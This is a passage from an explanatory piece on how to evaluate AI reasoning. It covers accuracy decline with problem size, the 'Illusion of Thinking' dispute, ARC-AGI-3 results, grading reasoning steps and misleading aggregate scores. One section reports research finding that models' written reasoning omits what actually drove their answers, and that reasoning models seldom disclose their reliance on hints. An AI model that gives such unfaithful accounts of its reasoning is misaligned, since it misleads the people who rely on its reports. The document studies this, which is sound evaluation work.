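The hard versions may also be harder in other ways, so the wrong answers are better evidence of misapplied techniques than the lower scores are. Suppose an employee under the four-week contract works 50, 30, 50 and 30 hours. The total is 160 hours, so the firm owes no overtime and the pay is $3,200. A model that follows the old weekly rule will answer $3,400. If the firm writes down this wrong answer before the test, it can count how many of the model's errors match. Errors that came only from the difficulty of the new contract would vary more.

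### Accuracy as a function of size

Size is the easiest kind of novelty to control. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, varied it in four simple tasks:

- addition: add up n whole numbers between 0 and 100
- brackets: decide whether n brackets are properly nested
- index: return the number at a given position in a list of n numbers
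- parity: decide whether a string of n zeros and ones contains an even number of ones

They tested five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The sizes ranged from 2 to 500, with 100 problems at each size. They fitted the success probability with an exponential curve:

p(n) = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

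Here "start" is the value the curve would have at size zero, and "floor" is the value it approaches for very large problems. The floor matters for brackets and parity, where a model that guesses is right half the time. The scale ν shows how slowly performance declines. When n equals ν, performance has fallen about 63% of the way from start to floor.

For addition, ν was 26.4 for the smallest model and 363.5 for the largest. If accuracy starts at 1 and has a floor of 0, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time and the largest about 76%. On 500 numbers, the largest model would succeed about 25% of the time. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, so the length of list a model could handle grew more slowly than its size.

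A model with the same small chance of going wrong at every step would show an exponential decline in accuracy. For the largest model, that chance would be about 0.3% for each number added. A model could therefore use the right method throughout and still score near zero on very long lists. A single accuracy figure for "addition" also depends almost entirely on the lengths of the lists in the test. Laber and colleagues tested only one family of models, released in early 2025, so the values of ν don't apply to current models.

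### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues, most of them at Apple, argued that reasoning models had fundamental limits. They tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could control and whose solutions a program can check move by move.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
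| Checker Jumping | Swap n red checkers with n blue ones by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the layout |

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested each model 25 times at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models. On easy puzzles, non-reasoning models did as well as or better than reasoning models. Reasoning models were ahead at medium sizes, but beyond some size every model's accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the collapse, the reasoning models started to use fewer tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving them the algorithm for Tower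 of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made almost no difference.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied within days. Its most damaging objection was that Shojaee and colleagues had included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution, and that their scoring program had marked models wrong for not solving them.

Lawsen also objected that long solutions exceed a model's output limit. At ten tokens a move, 13 disks take about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit, but 12 disks take about 41,000 and eight only about 2,600. In an earlier version of the reply, Lawsen had put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse, by assuming that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step. After commenters pointed out that they don't, Lawsen corrected the reply to argue instead that models choose to stop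 early, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They answered the objection about length by looking at the first wrong move, which typically came around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. This is a good answer, because a model that merely stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves.

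Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of Tower of Hanoi at a time to keep each answer short, and ran each size ten times. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used at most eight disks to avoid the dispute about length, and found a limit of roughly seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1.

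In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across on solvable puzzles with a boat for four. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, and were hard because very few sequences of moves solve them, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini easily solved puzzles with a boat for two, although Shojaee and colleagues had reported that their models mostly collapsed at three pairs with such a boat. That early collapse was therefore a weakness of particular models.

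Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, but ran too few trials to draw firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the training data probably includes such programs, and that they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves. Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different things, so someone who lets a model run code should test it with code.

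*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the models' failure at eight disks to small random errors that accumulate. Its tests always used ten disks, labeled in random order so that models couldn't recite a memorized solution, and varied only how many moves the models had to list. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, much as the error model predicts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors per move must become more frequent in larger puzzles, so a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. If the model went wrong on one move in 40, it would solve five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, less than half the time, but it almost always solved them. Shojaee and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed even at temperature zero, which suggests that the errors don't come only from randomness in choosing words.

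Systems built from language models can avoid the collapse. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that combines several methods for scaling up long tasks and completed one of more than a million steps without a mistake. Solving the puzzle with twenty disks takes just over a million moves. Without error correction, a model would have even odds of finishing only if it made no more than about 7 errors per 10 million moves.

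The original paper still shows that several models from the first half of 2025 made mistakes in long, exact procedures well before they ran out of space, even when they had the algorithm. This matters to anyone who wants a model to carry out hundreds of steps unaided. The larger River Crossing puzzles provide no evidence at all, and the other results don't support the paper's suggestion of fundamental barriers to reasoning.

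### Games without instructions

Unlike the puzzles in that dispute, which came with rules and a goal, ARC-AGI-3 gives the model neither. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. A model plays simple turn-based games and has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning by trying actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score rewards using few actions as well as finishing. The standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, out of a group of about 500 members of the public.

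ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covered two models that scored below 1% in May. The later scores that follow come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.82% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
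| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with this harness and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had reported in July that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6's scores. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also depended on such a harness.

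An evaluator who saw only the standard results could easily have concluded that Astra couldn't learn new rules, when the problem was that it had lost its notes. With the fuller harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than models even after models could solve the games.

Some systems that are much cheaper to run also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs an open model offline on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files as it plays.

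These scores are strong evidence that the best current models can work out unfamiliar rules in games of this type. The games are deterministic, with fixed goals, and ARC Prize warns that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. For example, a payroll firm with a confusing new contract may never get feedback on its mistakes as clear as the feedback in these games.

### Keeping test items new

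New problems can become easy for models within months. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes 100 questions from a workshop, 41 of which no model solved in the first round of tests. In September 2026, four months after the workshop, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 of the 100 in a single run. Leaked answers are probably not the main reason, because earlier models had together already solved all but two of the questions over three rounds.

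A model can also overfit to a type of test without having seen its items. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) warn of overfitting that depends on a model's knowledge and of new forms of contamination. Keeping the answers secret won't prevent this if developers can practice on similar public items.

One remedy is to keep producing new items. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EternalMath*, built an automated system that turns recent mathematics papers into test problems:

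1. Select papers from the past year or two with results that a program can compute.
2. Turn two or three theorems from each paper into templates.
3. Translate each template into a program that picks values and calculates the answer.
4. Run the program and reject any problem that fails its checks.
5. Remove problems that closely resemble published ones, and those that every model on a panel solves.

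About 400 papers yielded 891 templates. GPT-5.2 had the best score at the time, 49.4%. The system leaves out both results that no program can compute and problems that the whole panel solved, so the score does not measure success on research mathematics in general.

Automation doesn't remove the need for experts. Ma and colleagues had specialists work out 100 of the problems from scratch, and their answers matched the system's on 98. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of faulty problems runs from about 0.6% to 7%. An error rate near the top of that range would be a serious problem once models scored above 90%.

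Problems also stop being novel over time. A theorem from 2025 is new to a model whose training ended in 2024, but a later model may have been trained on its proof. The evaluator then needs a new batch, which may be harder or easier than the old one. Suppose a model scored 70% on last year's batch and its successor scores 65% on this year's. If the older model scores only 50% on the new batch, the successor is 15 points better on that batch, and the new problems are 20 points harder for the older model. The evaluator can make this comparison only while the older model is still available.

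## Checking whether the reasoning supports the answer

Suppose the payroll firm has tested a model on ordinary notes, rare ones and a few new kinds, and the model gets nearly all of them right. The firm wants to conclude that the model has a sound inference pattern, one whose steps follow from the note and the firm's actual pay rules. A high success rate is some evidence of this, because most bad methods fail often. But process reliabilism evaluates a process only by how often it gives true answers, so a process with a wrong step can still do well by that standard.

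### How a wrong step can leave the answer right

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LogiNumSynth*, describe a program that writes puzzles about invented facts. It gives people arbitrary numerical attributes, adds rules for deriving one attribute from another, and asks for a value that takes several rules to work out. In one five-step puzzle, the fourth step was 4 × 6,475 − 67 + 80, which is 25,913. The model wrote 26,047, which is what you get by adding 67 instead of subtracting it. The last step was

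min(88 × 25,913 − 96, −69) = −69

where min picks the smaller of two numbers. The first number is over two million with either value, so the answer is −69 both times. Any positive whole number at the fourth step would have led to the right answer. The model scored 1 for its answer and 0.6 for its process.

The payroll firm would have the same problem if it guaranteed every employee at least $600 a week. Someone who works 26 hours would earn $520, so the firm pays $600. A model that miscounts the hours as 24 calculates $480 but still answers $600.

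*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that grades each reasoning step against a supplied text, describes two other ways a model can make errors and still reach the correct answer. The model may use a memorized fact that happens to match the answer key instead of using the text, or it may detect a problem and correct its conclusion without fixing the earlier errors. Only the first is luck, because catching one's own mistake is fairly good reasoning.

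### Methods that work throughout the tested range

Varying a problem exposes a bad method only if the method gives a wrong answer on the new version. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), every prompting method solved one original problem almost perfectly. On a modified version, two methods that have the model write code failed on 9 of 11 instances, while plain written reasoning failed on 2.

Now suppose the firm counts only hours worked toward overtime, but its model counts all paid hours, including public holidays. An employee who works four ten-hour days and has an eight-hour paid holiday should get 48 × $20, or $960. The model adds overtime for eight of those hours and answers $1,040. If all the test notes come from two months without a public holiday, both rules give the same answer for every note. No number of extra notes from those months, or of variants with new names and hours,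 would reveal the difference.

The firm could add holidays to the test if it thought of them, but other wrong rules will always fit every note it has tried. The model's written steps can help, because a line such as "overtime applies to paid hours above 40" reveals the mistake even in a week when it doesn't affect the answer.

### Comparing the steps with a program's

A program that generates a problem can also record the intermediate quantities, such as the total hours and the overtime hours. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) does this for engineering problems. Experts wrote 150 templates that each compute a full reference solution, and 11 models answered 15 problems from each template. One check counts how many of the reference quantities appear in a model's answer. Another recalculates the arithmetic shown in the answer. It flags an answer that gives 0.95300 for 0.92979 to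 the power 2/3, for example, because the correct value is 0.95263.

The five best models scored between 96.9% and 98.8% on final answers. The second check flagged arithmetic slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of their correct answers, and the highest rate among the other models was 23.2%. The rate depends partly on how much arithmetic a model writes out. But Claude Sonnet 5 (14.3%) wrote out only about 1.6 times as many calculations as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.6%), so it must also have made more slips per calculation.

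Experts confirmed 171 of the 189 flags they ruled on, but the check misses many errors. In a separate study, experts marked 178 wrong steps behind correct answers, nearly all calculation slips. The arithmetic check, together with a model that graded the remaining steps, found only 36% of them. Misstated rules are even harder to catch. The researchers planted 60 in clean solutions without changing any numbers, like the holiday rule in a week without a holiday. The program's checks caught none of them, and four model graders caught at most about a third.

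Grading against a reference solution can also penalize a valid method. One correct derivation in the study skipped two of the three reference quantities, so it scored 1/3. Liu and colleagues avoid this by checking each step against the puzzle's facts and rules and giving full marks to any completely correct chain. In one puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 needed two steps where the reference solution had five.

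Their process scores have a different weakness, because they may partly measure how well a model fills in the required summary. Each model had to finish by listing every fact and rule it had used, and one model lost half its marks for leaving out a fact, although all its numbers were right. This may explain some of the gap between answer and process scores. On the hardest of the four main sets, GPT5-mini scored 94.4% on answers and 79.7% on process, while Qwen3-32B scored 72.2% and 13.5%. Showing Qwen3-1.7B three worked examples raised its process score on the easiest set from 13.0% to 31.5%, but its answer score rose only from 76.8% to 80.6%.

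Most of the work in this approach comes at the start. Experts needed six rounds of review to approve all 150 engineering templates, but checking another problem from an approved template takes very little work. The payroll firm could use the method on notes it generates from templates, but for real notes a clerk would have to work out the intermediate figures.

### Having people or models grade the steps

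People can grade steps that no program can compute, but slowly. *Hard2Verify* (2025) took over 500 hours of human work to label the steps in solutions to hard mathematics problems. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 200 solutions, so each took more than two and a half hours on average.

Models also graded the same solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.396 per solution and found 62.5% of the wrong steps. Three copies of a cheaper model, gpt-oss-120b, cost $0.062 per solution when they debated their verdicts, or $0.033 when another copy merged them. On a scale of 0 to 100 that combines catching wrong steps with passing right ones, Opus scored 73.7, the debate 82.3 and the merged verdicts 80.3.

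*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the usual criteria for grading a reasoning step into four groups: whether the step agrees with the information given, whether it is correct, whether earlier steps provide the information it depends on, and whether it helps to reach the answer. If a payroll model correctly works out an employee's average day but the answer doesn't require it, that step meets the first three criteria but not the last.

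Graders who agree on the criteria still disagree about particular steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to 79 hard physics questions. In a pilot, pairs of human graders agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first wrong one. The final labels combined the judgments of physicists and models, and the lead author settled disagreements.

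Of the 237 solutions, 83 had a wrong answer, 130 had a correct answer and no error, and 24 had a correct answer and at least one false step. Most of the errors in those 24 solutions were harmless. In eight solutions, the model corrected the error or made it while exploring an approach. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the result.

Only two of the 24 had a substantive failure in the supporting argument. One question asked, in part, whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers the frequency of a resonance. The model correctly answered that the mute lowers the frequency, but its argument was about the amplitude. The other question asked how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

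Two out of 154 correct answers is 1.3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 0.4% to 4.6% if we treat the solutions as independent. Yeadon and colleagues offer the two cases as illustrations, not as an estimate of how common such failures are.

When unsound arguments are this rare, even a good grader will produce mostly false alarms. Claude Fable 5, the best of the eight model graders in the study, flagged 72.6% of the solutions with errors and 3.9% of those without. Suppose the payroll firm has 1,000 correct answers, 20 of them with unsound arguments. A grader that flagged answers at the same rates would catch about 15 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 38 of the 980 sound ones, so nearly three in four of its flags would be wrong.

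Telling the grader the correct answer doesn't solve this. It raised the share of errors caught by 30 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong, because the grader could compare the two answers. There was no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues also told seven of the graders that a solution's own wrong answer was correct. The share of flawed solutions these graders flagged was then 66 points lower than with the true answer, and 39 points lower than with no answer. An evaluator who wants to measure the reasoning should therefore hide the answer key from the grader.

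Model graders can also give too much credit for style. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tended to reward polished technical vocabulary without checking whether the conditions of the argument held. It scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low.

### Changing a condition the argument depends on

The third check doesn't require anyone to grade the reasoning steps. *Position* (2026) describes a version in which the evaluator alters the factor treated as decisive in the model's reasoning, then sees whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

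For the earlier week of 10, 9, 9, 9 and 9 hours, suppose the model writes that overtime is due because the total, 46, is above 40. If the firm changes the last day to 3 hours, the total becomes 40, so the model's argument implies no overtime and pay of $800. If the model answers $850, it has used the daily rule, even though its explanation cited the weekly total.

At the earlier prices, testing the changed note costs $4 for a clerk's answer and $0.40 for ten model runs, which are enough to distinguish a consistent error from an occasional one. A pass is evidence only about the condition that changed. The model that counts paid holidays as hours worked would still pass this test, because the note doesn't mention a holiday.

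### Three figures that can't be compared

The studies of engineering and physics problems both report errors in the reasoning behind correct answers. Wang and colleagues also found such errors among the 1,920 solutions that one model, nemotron-3-super, wrote to the 30 problems of the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. A panel of other models found an average of 0.99 defects per solution when the answer was correct, 0.17 of them "fatal", and 4.86 when it was wrong, 2.31 of them fatal.

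Nobody checked these verdicts against human readings. But when nemotron-3-super retried the flagged problems, it answered 76.2% correctly with the panel's diagnoses and 71.2% with only the locations of the faulty steps, so the diagnoses seem to contain some useful information.

| Study | What counts as a defect | Who decides | Correct answers with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull and colleagues | A displayed calculation with the wrong result | A program | 0.6% to 14.3% for the five best models |
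| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false step | Physicists and models | 24 of 154 (16%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Any flaw rated minor or worse | A panel of models | 505 of 1,536 (33%) |

This table doesn't show that models reason worse in mathematics than in engineering, because the definitions, graders and solution lengths differ. The AIME solutions averaged about 154 steps, while half of the 24 physics solutions had ten or fewer, and longer solutions have more places to go wrong. The average of 0.99 defects also doesn't mean that 99% of solutions had a defect, since about two-thirds of the correct ones had none rated minor or worse.

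Some studies instead report the percentage of flawed solutions that reach the correct answer. In *GRACE*, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step did so. Among solutions with an error, 24 of 107 physics solutions (22%) and 505 of 877 AIME solutions (58%) reached the correct answer.

The measured rate of flawed reasoning can depend as much on the scoring cutoff as on the model. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers, but it tested three small, old models and counted any solution that scored below 0.8 on its scale as flawed.

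### The same wrong answer every time

Repeated runs can't rule out that a model is following a wrong rule, and a model can also write coherent steps that lead to a wrong answer. Akimitsu (2026) showed this in *Wrong and More Confident* with 60 graduate economics problems. Each problem had a second version with an added passage that looked relevant but didn't affect the solution. The experiment ran both versions five times on each of 38 models.

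| Average when models had to explain their answer | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 0.622 | 0.491 |
| Correct reasoning | 0.579 | 0.459 |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 0.859 | 0.846 |
| Consistency over five runs (1 = same answer every time) | 0.878 | 0.869 |

The passage led models to wrong answers, most of which still followed from the reasoning the models had written. An evaluator who checked only whether each answer was consistent with that reasoning would have missed nearly all of the errors the passage caused.

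The average consistency combines two opposite effects. The passage lowered consistency by 0.015 in models that reason by default and raised it by about 0.017 in the five models with no reasoning mode. Accuracy fell in both groups, with no detectable difference in the size of the drop. Akimitsu concludes that models without a reasoning mode repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models switch between answers. This is plausible, but the effects are small, and the consistency score doesn't distinguish repeated wrong answers from repeated right ones.

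Responses with no explanation counted as incorrect reasoning, and about 7% of the responses to the original problems had none, so the gap between 0.622 and 0.579 doesn't measure lucky answers either.

### Whether the model used the steps it wrote

Even a perfect grader can check only what the model wrote, and the model may have reached its answer some other way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the options of multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by up to 36%, yet the models' explanations never mentioned the order. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning disclose their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

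Sometimes the mismatch between reasoning and answer is visible in the model's written solution. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites known problems so that the unknown is a different quantity. In one case, a model derived the correct new answer, −1, but then reasoned back to 20, the answer to the original problem.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), however, describes research in which the written steps influenced the answer more when problems required more computation and when models had been trained for reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do well, although models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A payroll model probably needs its written steps for a correction that covers 30 weeks but may not need them for a single 40-hour week.

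Whether a model used the reasoning it wrote matters more for some claims than for others. A valid proof is valid however the model found it. But suppose a firm sees the right overtime rule in a model's steps and concludes that the model will handle a warehouse's irregular shifts. That conclusion assumes the model used the rule. Changing a condition in the problem and checking whether the answer still follows the rule tests this assumption better than reading more of the model's steps.

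### When to report a process score

An evaluation should report a process score alongside the success rate when someone will rely on the model's steps. If a firm sends employees the model's calculation with their pay, the calculation has to be correct as well as the amount. In mathematics, the goal is often a valid proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 reached the correct final answer about equally often but differed significantly in how often their proofs were valid.

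How often the reasoning supports the answer is also worth reporting when a bad method can easily reach the right answer, as on yes-or-no questions or under a pay guarantee, and when people will apply the result to problems outside the tested range. If the firm uses only the final figures, and next year's notes will be like the ones it tested, the success rate is enough, and a harmless slip in the working shouldn't count against the model.

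Gull and colleagues suggest that once models score near the maximum on final answers, their derivations are a better measure of progress. In their own results, though, the five best models also differed on a simpler measure, the share of templates on which a model solved all 15 problems, which ranged from 72% to 90%. An evaluator could try this measure before paying for graders.

The two scores should stay separate, because the firm couldn't tell from a blended figure whether to expect wrong payments or just untidy working. The process score also needs a definition of a defect and an estimate of how often the graders were wrong. The payroll firm could have a clerk read 100 randomly chosen correct answers without seeing the answer key. If the clerk finds no unsound arguments, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of correct answers have one, provided the clerk didn't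 miss any.

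## Where overall reliability scores mislead

Suppose a vendor offers the payroll firm another model, model C, to replace model A. Model A succeeds on 99% of routine notes, 90% of unusual ones and 40% of rare ones, which correct weeks that the firm has already paid for. Model C succeeds on 98%, 92% and 80%. Weighted by use, model A's overall success rate is 0.976, as before, and model C's is

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.92 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.973

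Model A has the higher score, but it fails on 60% of rare cases and model C on only 20%. Suppose a failure on a rare case costs 50 times as much as any other. Counting an ordinary failure as 1, the expected cost per note is

A: 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.60 × 50 = 0.318

C: 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.09 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 0.20 × 50 = 0.125

Model C is cheaper whenever a rare failure costs more than 1.8 times as much as an ordinary one, so the firm can choose between the models without a precise estimate of that cost. Model A would also lose its lead in the overall score if rare cases made up 2% of notes instead of 1%, with fewer routine notes to match. Model C would then lead by 0.971 to 0.970.

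### When models face different mixes of problems

That comparison tested both models on the same notes. Suppose the firm also tests models D and E on 1,000 notes, of which 900 cover a single week and 100 correct many past weeks at once. Model E runs out of time on 90 of the multi-week corrections, and the evaluator drops those runs.

| Kind of note | Model D | Model E, finished runs only |
|---|---|---|
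| Single week | 855 of 900 (95.0%) | 846 of 900 (94.0%) |
| Long correction | 60 of 100 (60.0%) | 5 of 10 (50.0%) |
| All notes | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) | 851 of 910 (93.5%) |

Model D is better on both kinds of note, but model E has the higher overall score because dropping the timeouts removed most of the hard notes from E's average. This is Simpson's paradox, which the statistician Edward Simpson described in 1951. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) points out that the paradox involves no logical contradiction. It can happen whenever someone combines success rates from groups whose relative sizes differ between the things compared.

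Counting the timeouts as failures lowers model E's score to 85.1%, which is the right figure for a firm that needs an answer within the time limit. Reweighting the finished runs to 90% single weeks and 10% long corrections gives 89.6%. That restores the correct order, but the score is probably still too high, since the ten long corrections model E finished were presumably among the easiest.

Timeouts are common enough that it matters whether they are counted. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyzes runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, and finds that the weakest agents ran out of time more often than they finished with a wrong answer. Dropping timeouts would therefore help the weakest agents most. The benchmark instead grades whatever state the agent left behind, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts pass. The analysis excludes the roughly 27% of runs that broke down for other technical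 reasons. This is reasonable, but if long tasks break down more often than short ones, it changes the mix of tasks being scored.

*Async-RBench* (2026) scores an agent that exhausts its budget like any other, but if a run fails because of a documented infrastructure fault, it repeats the run with the same task and settings. When comparing two modes, it uses only pairs of runs with valid scores in both.

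Sometimes nobody knows why a result is missing. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), one model returned empty responses in 2.2% of runs in one experiment and 19.6% in another. These could have biased the comparison in either direction, so the paper calculates lower and upper limits by counting all the missing results as 0 and then all as 1. If a server fault had caused model E's 90 missing results, the same method would put its score between 85.1% and 94.1%. Model D's 91.5% is within that range, so the firm couldn't tell which model scored higher.

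The set of scored tasks can also change when someone removes faulty ones. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that excluding flagged tasks raised the average score on all five benchmarks it examined, by about 13 points on one. Cleaning a benchmark is worthwhile, but a model's score on the cleaned version isn't comparable with another's score on the original. According to *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), close ranks on public leaderboards often don't establish which of two models is better once the comparison accounts for uncertainty and which tasks both models attempted.

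### Uneven results within one benchmark

Even when every model answers the same questions, an average may describe few of them well. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a score called HARMONY for how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Sort the questions into groups on which the model behaves similarly, judging by the probabilities it gives to possible answers.
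2. Calculate the model's accuracy in each group and overall.
3. Give each group a mass proportional to w × exp(−((group accuracy − overall accuracy)/b)²), where w is the group's share of the questions and b reflects how much the group accuracies typically differ.
4. Rescale the masses so that they add up to 1, and calculate −Σ mass × log(mass) / log(number of groups).

The result is 1 if the groups are equally large and the model is equally accurate on all of them. It falls towards 0 as the mass concentrates in one group.

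The method also works with groups chosen in advance, so the payroll firm can apply it to its three strata. With equal weights, model A scores 0.37 and model C scores 0.89, which reflects model A's weakness on rare cases. With weights based on use, model A scores 0.23 and model C scores 0.22. Rare cases then have so little weight that they hardly affect the HARMONY score, and a model that was equally accurate on all three strata would score only 0.33. A low score can therefore come from unequal weights as well as uneven performance. A high score doesn't mean that the model is accurate, since a model that failed every question would score 1 if the groups were equally large.

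Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 open models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found large differences between benchmarks. They then removed similar questions from overrepresented groups. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed about the same, but accuracy on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, often shifted significantly. This contrast may partly come from how many questions they removed, because their formula cuts up to half of the questions from low-scoring benchmarks and as few as 5% from high-scoring ones. In a separate analysis of two small models during training, HARMONY rose after an early dip while average accuracy changed only slightly.

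*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) studies how a benchmark's mix of subjects affects model rankings. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, labeled by subject and skill. Among 15 open models, 31 of the 105 possible pairs (29.5%) changed order between Science and Art & Sports. Some of these models score so closely that chance could reverse their order, and the program that assigned subjects was right only about 87% of the time. But overall scores also understated differences within subjects. Among pairs with overall accuracies within five points of each other, the median gap was 1.24 points overall and 4.70 points within a subject.

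Benchmarks used as general tests differ in their mix of subjects. Humanities and social science account for 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena but more than half of those in MixEval and MMLU. Across repeated draws of 1,000 English questions under four different mixes, a model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points on average. For a legal chatbot, a test made up of questions involving law, reasoning and free-form answers ranked a different model first than a balanced general test did.

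The ranking of two models can also reverse depending on the kind of rewording. When Thomas and Thomas changed the order of a comparison in a theorem, GPT-4o tied for first among nine models and Claude Sonnet came seventh. When they replaced a term with its definition, Sonnet came third and GPT-4o seventh. They treat such reversals cautiously because the smallest groups contained only about 25 items.

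### A higher average with lower scores on some tasks

A higher average after a model update can also hide declines on some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after the reinforcement learning that raised its average on Thinkingbox, the benchmark of office tasks. In banking support, its mean success rate rose from 0.479 to 0.624. Of the 104 tasks, 69 had higher observed success rates after training, 28 had lower ones and seven were unchanged.

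Some of these changes are noise, since each rate comes from only 20 runs. Milletarì and Kundu calculated a 95% interval for each change and found that 46 of the 97 intervals excluded zero. Their count doesn't separate gains from losses, so we can't tell how many of the 28 declines were real. All five fictional companies show a similar pattern.

| Scenario | Mean before | Mean after | Tasks up | Tasks down | Changes beyond noise |
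|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 0.534 | 0.627 | 62 | 24 | 35 |
| Auto insurance | 0.479 | 0.565 | 58 | 28 | 32 |
| Consulting | 0.457 | 0.545 | 57 | 30 | 41 |
| Retail | 0.640 | 0.679 | 45 | 16 | 10 |
| Banking support | 0.479 | 0.624 | 69 | 28 | 46 |

The last column is only a rough count. With 20 runs, a success rate near 50% has to change by more than 30 percentage points before its interval excludes zero, so the method misses many smaller changes. Near 0% or 100%, the intervals are too narrow. For example, a drop from 20 successes to 16 counts as beyond noise, although chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about one time in ten.

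The update would benefit a bank that gets equal numbers of requests for all 104 tasks, but it might not benefit one whose customers mostly ask for one of the 28 tasks with lower scores after the update. That bank should rerun the 28 tasks before switching. Running each version 40 more times on each of these tasks would take 2,240 runs and show whether most of the larger changes are real.

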